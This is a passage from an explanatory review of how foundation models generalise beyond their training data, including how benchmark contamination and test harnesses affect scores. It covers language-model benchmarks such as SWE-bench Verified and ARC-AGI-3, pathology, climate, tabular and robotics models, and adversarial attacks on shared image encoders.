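Chat models have usually gone through several rounds of such tuning. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (January 2026), Munjal, Christophe and colleagues compared eight chat models with the base models they were made from. One test was MedCalc, a set of over 1,000 clinical calculations such as drug dosages and risk scores. Each model attempted every question 20 times, and its score is the percentage of questions it answered correctly at least once.

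| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 42.7 | 30.4 |
| SmolLM-3B | 61.9 | 39.3 |
| Llama3-3B | 62.1 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1 | 60.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 51.7 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 76.2 | 70.1 |

The base model scored higher than its tuned version in six of the eight pairs. Without worked examples in the prompt, the tuned version of Llama3-70B scored 33 points below its base model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With eight examples, the gap shrank to 4 points.

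These results are weaker evidence than they look. The base models had to begin each of their 20 attempts with a different token, while the tuned models sampled their attempts at random. A question counted as solved if any attempt was correct, which favors varied attempts, and the procedure forced variety only on the base models. The effect can be large. For example, a model with an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt solves 88% of questions within 20 attempts, since 1 − 0.9²⁰ is 0.88. A model that always repeats itself and answers 60% of questions correctly scores only 60%, even though it is six times as likely to be right on a single attempt. Munjal and colleagues left a comparison with identical sampling to future work.

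The data may also contain an error, because the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B have identical scores in six of MedCalc's seven categories despite coming from different developers. Without those two pairs, the base model leads in four of the remaining six.

The tuned models also differ in both their training data and their mix of supervised and reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause or test the claims about reinforcement learning. Medical calculation may not be out-of-distribution for these models, because their developers may have included similar problems in the tuning data. The results do show that an advantage on one benchmark may disappear with a different subject or prompt.

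### Facts that a model can build on

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (October 2026), Mehri and Schütze asked which of a language model's facts help it learn new ones. They took relations the model already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then fine-tuned the model on statements framed as facts about an invented novel, such as that the emblem of Paris is the crab. The statements never mentioned continents. They tested whether the model would also give the crab as the emblem of Munich, which was left out of the fine-tuning.

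Before fine-tuning, the researchers had trained a linear probe to predict each place's continent from the model's internal features for its name. They repeated the procedure for 70 relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The more accurate the probe was for a relation, the better the fine-tuned model extended the new labels to unfamiliar names. Within each model, the correlation across relations was between 0.87 and 0.92.

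The probe measured more than how well the model knew the facts, since some relations that a model could recite reliably supported hardly any generalisation. The correlation was still between 0.70 and 0.82 after controlling for the model's accuracy on the original relation, the number of answers and training examples, and how common the names were in pre-training text. The mistakes followed the same pattern. For example, a fine-tuned model's answer of "zebra" for Munich can be translated back to "Asia". Answers translated this way were more often among the probe's top guesses than among the answers the original model gave when asked directly. However, the researchers did not vary how readable a relation was to test its effect, so a common cause could explain both readability and generalisation.

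This result is probably consistent with feature distortion. Mehri and Schütze fine-tuned every weight until the models answered all the training examples correctly, and the models still made good use of their original features. But Munich is much like the cities in the fine-tuning data, so its features probably vary in the same directions as theirs. In the two-input example, Munich corresponds to another input with x₂ = 0, on which the fine-tuned model is still right. The experiment changed the wording of the test sentence but did not include a large shift in the subjects themselves, which is where Kumar and colleagues found the damage.

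## How language models are tested outside their training data

Researchers could check whether CLIP recognised sketches without having trained on any because they could sort through the public LAION images they used. Most developers of large language models keep their training data private, and those data cover much of the web, so an outsider cannot be certain that a test question is out-of-distribution (OOD). Even for OLMo2, a family of language models with open training data, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, could not establish whether the models had been trained on the study's test sets, because searching that much text requires an enormous index.

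Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests. They test a model on other data sets for the same task, alter problems that may have been in its training data, or write new kinds of tasks.

### Other data sets for the same task

Boglioni and colleagues studied natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A woman is playing the violin" implies "A woman is making music". They fine-tuned OLMo2 and an older model family, OPT, on 32, 64 or 128 examples from one of two data sets, SNLI or MNLI, then tested the models on the other data set and six more. They kept each model's own word-prediction layer instead of adding a randomly initialised output layer, which Kumar and colleagues linked to distorted features.

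The table gives the average accuracy of the largest models over three runs, after tuning on 128 examples from SNLI. Guessing gives 50% on every set.

| Test set | OPT-30B | OLMo2-32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

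OPT seems to generalise well if it is tested only on MNLI, but its PAWS results alone would suggest that it had learned nothing useful for other datasets. OLMo2 is 20 points better on PAWS and 16 points worse on SciTail.

A model that is better at the original task tends to do better on most other test sets, which can make generalisation look like a single property. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues measured accuracy at many checkpoints during fine-tuning. For each test set, they fitted a curve that predicts out-of-distribution accuracy from in-distribution accuracy, and calculated how far each checkpoint was above or below the curve. The partial correlation between two test sets is the correlation between these differences. The differences resemble effective robustness, except that the baseline comes from checkpoints of one model rather than many models.

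An invented example shows why this matters.

| Checkpoint | In-distribution | Set A | Surplus on A | Set B | Surplus on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 62% | +2 | 54% | −1 |
| 2 | 84% | 64% | −2 | 59% | +1 |
| 3 | 88% | 70% | −2 | 62% | +1 |
| 4 | 92% | 80% | +2 | 63% | −1 |

Accuracy on both sets rises throughout, with an ordinary correlation of 0.84. But whenever accuracy on A is higher than predicted, accuracy on B is lower than predicted, so the partial correlation is −1.

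The real partial correlations followed no stable pattern. Two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not grow with model size, and training on SNLI rather than MNLI made little difference. A good result on one out-of-distribution test set is therefore weak evidence about performance on another, even for the same task.

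The experiment covers only one task and models of up to 32 billion parameters. Successive checkpoints of one run are also closely related, so some of the large correlations may be accidental. A model that generalises well can still score low on another data set if the makers of that data set drew the line between "yes" and "no" differently. PAWS, for instance, was originally a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases. A high score is little evidence of generalisation if the data set was in the model's pre-training data.

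### Altered problems

If a model may have seen a problem in training, a tester can change the problem so that a memorised answer no longer works. Changing the numbers in a word problem changes the answer but not the method. Adding an irrelevant fact tests whether the model uses only the facts that matter. Changing a rule, as in the swapped sentiment labels and off-by-one addition described earlier, tests whether the model can follow the new rule instead of the familiar one.

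*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested how accuracy changes with the probability of the correct answer as a piece of text. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding procedure was the same. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned school mathematics problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers. Accuracy fell when only the numbers changed, and it fell by up to 65% when the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem about picking kiwis, some models subtracted five because the text mentioned that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so these figures are weak evidence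 about current systems, but the method is still useful.

Suppose a model solves 95% of the published problems but only 85% of versions with new numbers. It may have memorised some of the originals, or the new numbers may make the arithmetic harder, as when 12 × 10 becomes 37 × 46. One way to check is to give both versions to a model trained before the originals were published. If that model also loses 10 points, the new versions are probably harder, but if its score doesn't drop, memorisation is the more likely explanation.

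A score that does not drop is also hard to interpret. Anyone with a template can generate thousands of variants and train a model on them, and the model may then handle new numbers perfectly but still fail on a problem with a different structure. An irrelevant fact can also be ambiguous, since a person might reasonably wonder why a teacher mentioned that some kiwis were small.

### Looking for contamination directly

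Coding benchmarks are especially exposed to contamination because their problems usually come from public projects. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report of a bug or a missing feature, along with the code from before the issue was resolved. The model's changes must then pass tests that it cannot see. However, the programmers' original solution is on the web and may therefore be in the model's training data.

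OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 earlier problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the set in February 2026. To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. GPT-5 was given the problem and its solution, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. Another model judged how much specific information each reply contained, and a further check looked for cases in which GPT-5 had revealed too much.

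All three models could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem statement for at least some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the code change, including the line numbers.

Recall this exact is strong evidence that a model has seen the material. Failure to recall is weak evidence that it has not, because the model may have learned from a solution without being able to recite it, or the 15 turns may not have included a question that would prompt recall. OpenAI also presented its findings as examples and did not count how many problems each model could recall, so the findings do not show how many points contamination added to any model's score.

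Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six people reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some hidden tests required a particular implementation. One imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem statement never mentioned, so correct solutions that used a different name failed. Other tests checked for features that the statement did not ask for.

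That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the full set. If no model could solve those and the rest were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem statement did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. The model may have learned this from ordinary programming text, such as the release notes, without ever seeing the benchmark. Such knowledge is useful to someone who wants help with that software, and is a problem only if the score is taken to measure how well the model would do on unfamiliar code.

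Other detection methods use a model's probabilities or its continuations. Min-K%++ checks whether even the least predictable words of a text are unusually probable for the model, a possible sign that it has memorised the text. "Time travel" prompting tests whether a model can complete a test item from its beginning. Boglioni and colleagues tried both on OPT and OLMo2, but the results were inconclusive in most cases. The models had apparently not memorised the test sets outright, but weaker forms of exposure remained possible.

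OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in that benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete solution from memory. But OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too, noting that frontier models' scores on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months.

### Tasks built to be new

Keeping test items secret prevents a model from memorising them, but a developer can still train on tasks of the same kind. This is the language-model counterpart of domain contamination in images. The best-documented case involves two sets of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025). Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the tests, scores models on private puzzles.

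The foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) how a developer could still prepare a model for the puzzles. A model generates new puzzles of the same type and tries to solve them, a program checks the solutions, and training continues on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of repetitions, the training puzzles cover the possibilities so densely that the model has little left to work out during the test. The foundation believes something like this has happened, whether deliberately or not. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the standard colour code for ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not how much that helped it.

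ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to experiment to work out what the moves do, guess what counts as winning, and then plan. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The designers checked the games for overlap, treating two as too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are private, harder, and deliberately unlike the public ones.

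The score reflects how many moves a model takes, not just the share of games it can complete. If a person takes h moves to finish a level and the model takes a, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, with a limit on how much it can gain by using fewer moves than the person. A model that takes twice as many moves gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%, while one that finishes every level in twice as many moves as a person scores 25%.

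When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among models, at 0.50%. The foundation reports that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low estimate of human performance, but its estimate is compatible with the foundation's report, because a game counts as solvable even if eight of its ten testers don't finish it.

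### Two scores for one model

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on 55 private games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9% for the same model on the same games. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model can remember between moves.

The Standard harness, used for every company's models, keeps only what a model writes in its visible replies. It discards the model's hidden reasoning after every move and drops the oldest messages once the record grows too long. If a model works out on move 20 that a blue square opens a door but doesn't write that down, it may have to work it out again on move 21. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories into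 summaries. The table gives Astra's scores at four settings for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort makes a large difference with the Standard harness but almost none with the adapter. Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

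The 99.9% is a real result, but it measures a model together with a memory system, so it is not comparable with the 0.50% from March. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a common mistake of this kind, which TNW had also made. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the lower figure came from the Standard harness. The comparable rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol also gains from better memory. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on the same two features.

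Which score matters depends on what the reader wants to know. In July 2026, OpenAI argued for turning on these memory features because its models train with them and its own products use them. ARC Prize responded, as The Decoder reported, that it leaves company-specific settings out of its official scores to keep comparisons fair. The games are equally new under both harnesses, but the adapter score is probably the better measure of how a deployed system copes with an unfamiliar game.

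A harness can also contain human knowledge about the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness that people built with as much of their own understanding of the games as they could, and it scored 95.3% on the public games. OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness with memory and the ability to run code, scored 5.2%.

In an earlier trial, researchers designed harnesses while looking at only three public games, then tested them on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Neither game was among the original three, so the example shows that the gains carried over unevenly to unseen games. *ARC-AGI-3* instead takes it as clear evidence that such gains do not carry over.

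### Broader coverage or broader ability

Scores may be rising because training data now cover more kinds of task, or because models have become better at tasks their training does not cover. Broader coverage clearly explains part of the rise on SWE-bench Verified, since models can recite some of the answers. Recited answers cannot explain Astra's result in the same way, because the games used for scoring were private, though there is a small risk of a leak because OpenAI and other developers reach the games through an external connection when ARC Prize runs a test.

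Astra's records of play also suggest that it was working something out. It invented a compact notation for each game to list the objects, the effect of each control and the planned order of moves. With the adapter, it used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, which a model trying moves blindly could not have done. The comparison excludes people who gave up on a level.

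Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the more sceptical view that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. ARC Prize's description of the adapter gives little support for this, since it mentions only ways of managing memory and no instructions for particular games. It is harder to rule out that the model was trained on similar games. A developer could study the 25 public games, generate thousands like them and train on those, as ARC Prize suspects happened with the earlier puzzles. ARC Prize wants its official scores to represent systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test, but a tester who sees only a model's answers cannot inspect its training.

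The annual ARC Prize competition shows how well systems built for a benchmark can score on it. Entrants use open models and have no internet access. In 2025, the winners scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a small model, synthetic puzzles and further training during the test. In the December 2026 results, the best entry scored 91.25%, according to the winning team's announcement, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the winner's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 72.56%. The competition uses a different set of private games from the one on which Astra scored 62.7%, so the two scores cannot be used to rank the systems. But the winning score shows that a system built to play such games can do well on ARC-AGI-3, regardless of what else it can do.

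Coverage and ability also overlap, because a model that has practised on thousands of invented games may have learned to explore, test guesses and give up bad ones. These skills are useful, but it is unclear how far they transfer. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real problems. ARC Prize does not claim that the skills transfer very far, and it says that Astra's result does not amount to general intelligence.

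A model's first score on a new kind of task is more informative than a later one because developers have had less chance to train for the task. The March scores on ARC-AGI-3 were close to first scores in this sense, but the test harness discarded each model's reasoning after every move, which probably made the models look less capable than they were. Rerunning those models with their reasoning preserved would show how much of the rise in scores since March came from better memory and how much from new training.

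## How foundation models perform in medicine, science and robotics

Bommasani and colleagues hoped that foundation models would bring large gains in fields with little task-specific data, such as medicine, law and education, because a team with too few labels to build its own model could adapt a shared one. In one of their examples, an algorithm graded an introductory computer-science exam at Stanford as well as human teaching assistants did. It used a foundation model adapted to public code, plus a small data set for each exam question.

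Testing this promise requires comparing the foundation model with a specialist model trained only for the task. If a specialist needs 1,000 labelled images to match a foundation model adapted with 100, pre-training has saved 900 labels. The comparison should also include a distribution shift, because a model that works in one hospital or workshop is of limited use if it fails in the next. Recent studies in medicine, climate science and robotics have mostly tested models under distribution shift without measuring label savings.

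### Hospital signatures in tissue images

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope. A pathology foundation model learns from millions of images of these slices, and a laboratory can then train a small classifier on the model's features to detect tumours.

Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, which changes the image in ways unrelated to disease. According to BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, a linear probe on the features of current models can identify the hospital a slide came from with 88–98% accuracy. The theory of stable patterns may explain why models keep this information. View-matching training favours patterns that barely change between views, and the hospital's effect on the image is one of these, because two crops of one slide share the same stain and scanner.

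The hospital signature does harm when a classifier uses it as a shortcut. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of tumour and healthy images, with 90% of the tumour images from hospital A and 90% of the healthy ones from hospital B. A classifier that only recognises the hospital would be 90% accurate but miss every tumour from hospital B. BIFOLD describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant piece of tissue as normal because of the hospital it came from.

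Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, introduced a benchmark for this problem called PathoROB. It contains about 100,000 image patches from 34 medical centres, in 28 biological classes such as types of tissue or cancer. Its main measure is the robustness index, which *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) writes out in full. For each patch, one finds the k patches with the most similar features, leaving out any from the same physical sample. The index is then

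RI = S / (S + H),

where S counts neighbours of the same class from a different hospital, and H counts neighbours of a different class from the same hospital. Both counts are totals over all patches.

Suppose a patch has ten neighbours. Four share both its class and its hospital, three share only the class, two share only the hospital, and one shares neither. The index ignores the first four and the last one, because they do not show whether class or hospital mattered more. The score is therefore 3/(3 + 2), or 0.6. In a collection with two classes and two hospitals in equal numbers, features with no information about either would score about 0.5, so a lower score means that the features reflect the hospital more than the biological class.

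The result depends on k, the number of nearest neighbours. PathoROB finds the k at which each model's neighbours best predict the biological class, then uses the median of these values for every model.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports scores between 0.463 and 0.877 for the 20 models tested. Models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692). These scores cannot be compared with those in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), which used an earlier index that could exceed 1. Standardising the stain colours and then correcting the features for differences between hospitals reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

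### Fine-tuning the hospital away

In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues at the company Waiv fine-tuned ten pathology models without labels. The average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and every model improved.

The change was largest in Phikon-v2, whose index rose from 0.02 to 0.70 on lymph-node images from five Dutch hospitals. The researchers also clustered these images by their features and compared the clusters with the hospitals and with the presence of cancer. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance.

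| Phikon-v2 | Agreement with hospital | Agreement with cancer status |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.01 | 0.67 |

The original clusters probably matched the scanner type more closely than the hospital. Three of the five hospitals used the same type of scanner, and their images formed a single cloud. If all five had supplied equal numbers of images, clusters that matched scanner type perfectly would have an agreement of 0.48 with the hospital, close to the measured 0.46.

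None of the five hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning, so the improvement carried over to new hospitals, though not necessarily to new types of scanner. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) also found fewer traces of the source data set after training a small adapter with strongly altered images.

Filiot and colleagues found that removing information about the scanner did not, on average, remove useful information too. They report a 43% improvement in performance, which is the average fall in the models' summed ranks on three benchmarks. The scores themselves rose much less. The average on 63 tasks, such as predicting mutations and survival, rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity from 0.398 to 0.411.

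The main text does not describe the fine-tuning recipe, so other groups cannot easily repeat the work, though they can test the two tuned models that Waiv released. Filiot and colleagues also acknowledge that the robustness index is only a proxy. It describes how features are arranged, not how often a diagnosis will be wrong, which is what a hospital needs to know.

### Accuracy on dissimilar tissue

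Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, measured the accuracy of twelve pathology models and two ResNets, an older type of image network. They left every model unchanged and trained a linear probe to detect cancer in each of four data sets.

Yajnik and colleagues first used a standard test, in which they split the images into five parts at random, trained on four and tested on the fifth. In a harder test, they grouped images with similar features and kept each group together, so the test images differed from anything in the training set. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

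Average AUC fell by 0.02 on one data set and by 0.23 on another, PanNuke. The PanNuke figure overstates the effect of the shift, because the data set's standard split put images from the same patients in both training and test sets, which made the original score too high. The larger pathology models lost about 0.07 on average, while the ResNets and smaller pathology models lost up to 0.36. Increasing model size beyond about 600 million parameters brought no further benefit.

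Pathology pre-training therefore gave better features than the ResNets had. The ResNets were frozen too, and nobody trained a whole network on the task for comparison, so the result doesn't show that the pathology model would beat a specialist model.

Filiot and colleagues found that Phikon-v2's features grouped images by scanner. Yet the model was among the best in a separate test with artificial changes such as noise, blur and altered stain colours. For ImageNet models, too, robustness to artificial corruptions predicted robustness to natural shifts poorly.

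There is less evidence on how many labels foundation models save. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a 2026 study of seven models on soft-tissue tumours, reports encouraging robustness to new stains and scanners, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. This suggests that adaptation can require little additional data, but the result does not measure the number of labels saved.

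### Adding a foundation model to a specialist

Segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or tumour in a three-dimensional scan, allows a closer comparison with a specialist model. In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization and How to Fix It*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) trained segmentation networks either on raw scans or on features from anatomix, a foundation model trained on synthetic images. On scans unlike the training data, the anatomix features did no better than raw scans with heavy augmentation (random alterations of the training images), even though the features change little from one scanner to another.

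Augmentation is a strong alternative to foundation models. On six data sets in which the type of scan, the hospital or the severity of disease changed, an ordinary network had an average Dice score of 48.8, where 100 means perfect overlap with the correct outline. The best augmentation method raised the score to 58.0.

Diaz and colleagues argue that stable features limit accuracy because they leave out useful details of the scan. Giving the network both the features and the raw image is not enough, since it can do well on familiar scans by using only the image. They therefore hid randomly chosen inputs during training, which forced the network to learn from both. They report strong gains from this method, with many labels and with few. Here the foundation model was a useful addition to a specialist model, but its features could not replace the scan.

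### Climates outside the historical range

Physical simulations of the climate are slow, so researchers train neural networks called emulators to approximate their results quickly. Emulators have to predict conditions warmer than any in the historical record, so they are meant to be used under distribution shift.

In *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) compared ClimaX, a climate foundation model, with two smaller networks, U-Net and ConvLSTM. They trained all three on simulated data for 1850–2014 to predict temperature and precipitation from four emissions, including carbon dioxide and methane. They then tested the models on 2015–2023 and on a low-emissions and a high-emissions scenario, both running to 2100. The table shows how much each model's error changed relative to held-out historical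 data, for one of the two climate simulations used.

| Test | Variable | U-Net | ConvLSTM | ClimaX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2023 | Temperature | −2.9% | −3.6% | +4.8% |
| 2015–2023 | Precipitation | +2.3% | +1.9% | +5.2% |
| Low emissions | Temperature | −3.6% | −4.2% | +4.6% |
| Low emissions | Precipitation | +4.2% | +3.8% | +4.8% |
| High emissions | Temperature | −3.9% | −4.6% | +8.2% |
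| High emissions | Precipitation | +7.2% | +6.7% | +8.4% |

ClimaX had lower error than the two smaller networks in every test, including under shift, but it also had the largest percentage increases in error. This is partly because the same absolute increase is a larger percentage of a smaller starting error. That does not explain the temperature results, where ClimaX got worse and the other two improved.

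ClimaX's lead is a weak result. All three models had errors of 0.8 to 1.1, even on historical data, while the best emulators typically achieve 0.2 to 0.3. ClimaX was also pre-trained on a broad archive of historical climate simulations, so it already had some exposure to the simulations used in the test. The study did not include a ClimaX trained from scratch, so it cannot show whether the lead came from pre-training or from the model's design. All three models used the same task data, so the results do not show that pre-training reduces the number of labels needed.

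The difficulty also occurs outside foundation models. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) trained other machine-learning emulators on one group of seasonal data, tested them on the rest, and concluded that they were not robust.

### Predictions from tables

Banks and hospitals keep much of their data in tables, with one row per person and one column per measurement. The usual specialized model for such data is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A tabular foundation model instead reads the labelled rows as context and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights, much as a language model learns from examples in a prompt. Many of these models learn to do this from millions of artificial tables.

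In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine tabular foundation models on three distribution shifts. The models had to predict voting in the American South from data on other regions, high lead levels in children from data on households at a different poverty level, and loan repayment when the share of people who repay had changed. The gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution AUC ranged from 0.003 to 0.060, and was smallest for voting and largest for lead. Models that scored higher in-distribution also tended to score higher under shift, as in "accuracy on the line".

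The loan results are hard to interpret. A pure label shift should not change AUC, because AUC compares positive cases with negative ones regardless of how common each is. Either something else also changed or the measurement was noisy. The in-distribution test had only 278 rows, which gives an AUC near 0.72 a standard error of about 0.03 even with balanced classes.

Loza and colleagues also conclude that pre-training on real tables does not improve robustness, but they group the models inconsistently. They count Google's TabFM among the models trained on real data, yet describe its training data as hundreds of millions of synthetic tables.

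The study did not test decision trees, the usual specialist models, so it cannot show whether a foundation model beats them under distribution shift. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) claims that tabular foundation models now lead on standard benchmarks without a shift. For other settings, it claims only that the developers' newest model is "competitive" with heavily tuned trees. Both claims come from the company that sells access to the model.

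Loza and colleagues cite earlier work in which TabPFN beat tree-based models on small tables, which gives some support to the promise for small data sets, but they did not themselves vary the number of labelled rows. Large tables are a problem for these models because memory use grows quickly with the number of rows. Mitra could take no more than 10,000 training rows, and two other models produced no results for the voting data, which had 37,548 rows and 380 columns.

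### Robots in changed scenes

In robotics, the labeled examples are demonstrations. A person usually guides the robot through the task, and each demonstration takes time to record. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers pre-train it on data from many robots, then fine-tune it on a few demonstrations of the task they need. As with CLIP, this fine-tuning can make the model less robust.

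*RAFT* (Grover, Kolobov and Shah, 2026) adds a step before the fine-tuning. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, annotates the demonstrations with information such as object positions and the arm's path. The robot model learns to produce these annotations through low-rank adapters. The researchers then freeze the adapters and train much of the rest of the model on the movements.

They tested this on a one-armed robot that had to pick up a toy and put it in a bowl, after 50 demonstrations.

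| Scene | Ordinary fine-tuning | RAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the demonstrations | 60% | 63% |
| New object colours | 33% | 83% |
| Extra objects on the table | 25% | 75% |
| Different tabletop | 25% | 65% |

RAFT succeeded in 75.0% of all trials with changed scenes, compared with 27.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. Oddly, RAFT did better in changed scenes than in the original one, possibly because there were few trials or the original scene was harder. In one task, a two-armed robot had to open a box and put a toy inside after training on 100 demonstrations. Across the original and changed scenes, RAFT completed this task in 70% of trials and ordinary fine-tuning in 35%. When ordinary fine-tuning failed, the robot had usually opened the box but not placed the toy inside.

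The advantage was much smaller in simulation. RAFT's success rate averaged 83% at picking up objects, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning, and 39% at opening a drawer, compared with 29%. Success at picking up objects fell to 63% when the researchers trained on annotations and movements together instead of in sequence, and to 74% when they let the adapters change during the second stage.

Grover and colleagues suggest that RAFT preserves information the model needs for the task. Their probes only partly support this. A linear probe identified the object with 40% accuracy from the original model, 45% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 51–53% from RAFT's later layers. Ordinary fine-tuning had therefore not erased this information, and RAFT seems to have added more of it.

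Every method in the comparison started from a pre-trained robot model. The results therefore show that the adaptation method matters a great deal, but they do not show whether an adapted model beats a specialist trained from scratch on the same 50 demonstrations. In simulation without a shift, RAFT had no advantage after 25 demonstrations, when both methods succeeded in 46.2% of trials. It took a modest lead with more demonstrations, and with the full set of 106 it succeeded in 95.3% of trials, compared with 90.6% for the other method.

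## How flaws pass from a foundation model to systems built on it

How a foundation model is adapted may affect which of its faults survive, as well as how it copes with changed scenes. Bommasani and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2021, that "the defects of the foundation model are inherited by all the adapted models downstream". They warned that, because so many language systems were adapted from a few models such as BERT, each of those models could become a single point of failure.

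A flaw in a foundation model can pass to a system built on it only if adaptation leaves the cause of the flaw in place. This is most likely when developers don't retrain the part of the model that contains the flaw.

### Crafted inputs

Adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to make a model fail, usually target a single task. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) compares them with attacks on the image encoder, the network that turns an image into features. When a classifier and a system that outlined objects used the same DINOv2 encoder, an image altered to fool the classifier had only a limited effect on the other system. An image altered to disturb the encoder's features harmed the performance of both. Products from different companies can therefore fail on the same image if they share an encoder.

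In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) measured how much attacks damage systems built on a small, frozen DINOv2 model, and tested a defence that alters each image before it reaches the encoder. The table shows results under an attack designed to survive image processing, with accuracy for classification and comparable scores out of 100 for the other tasks.

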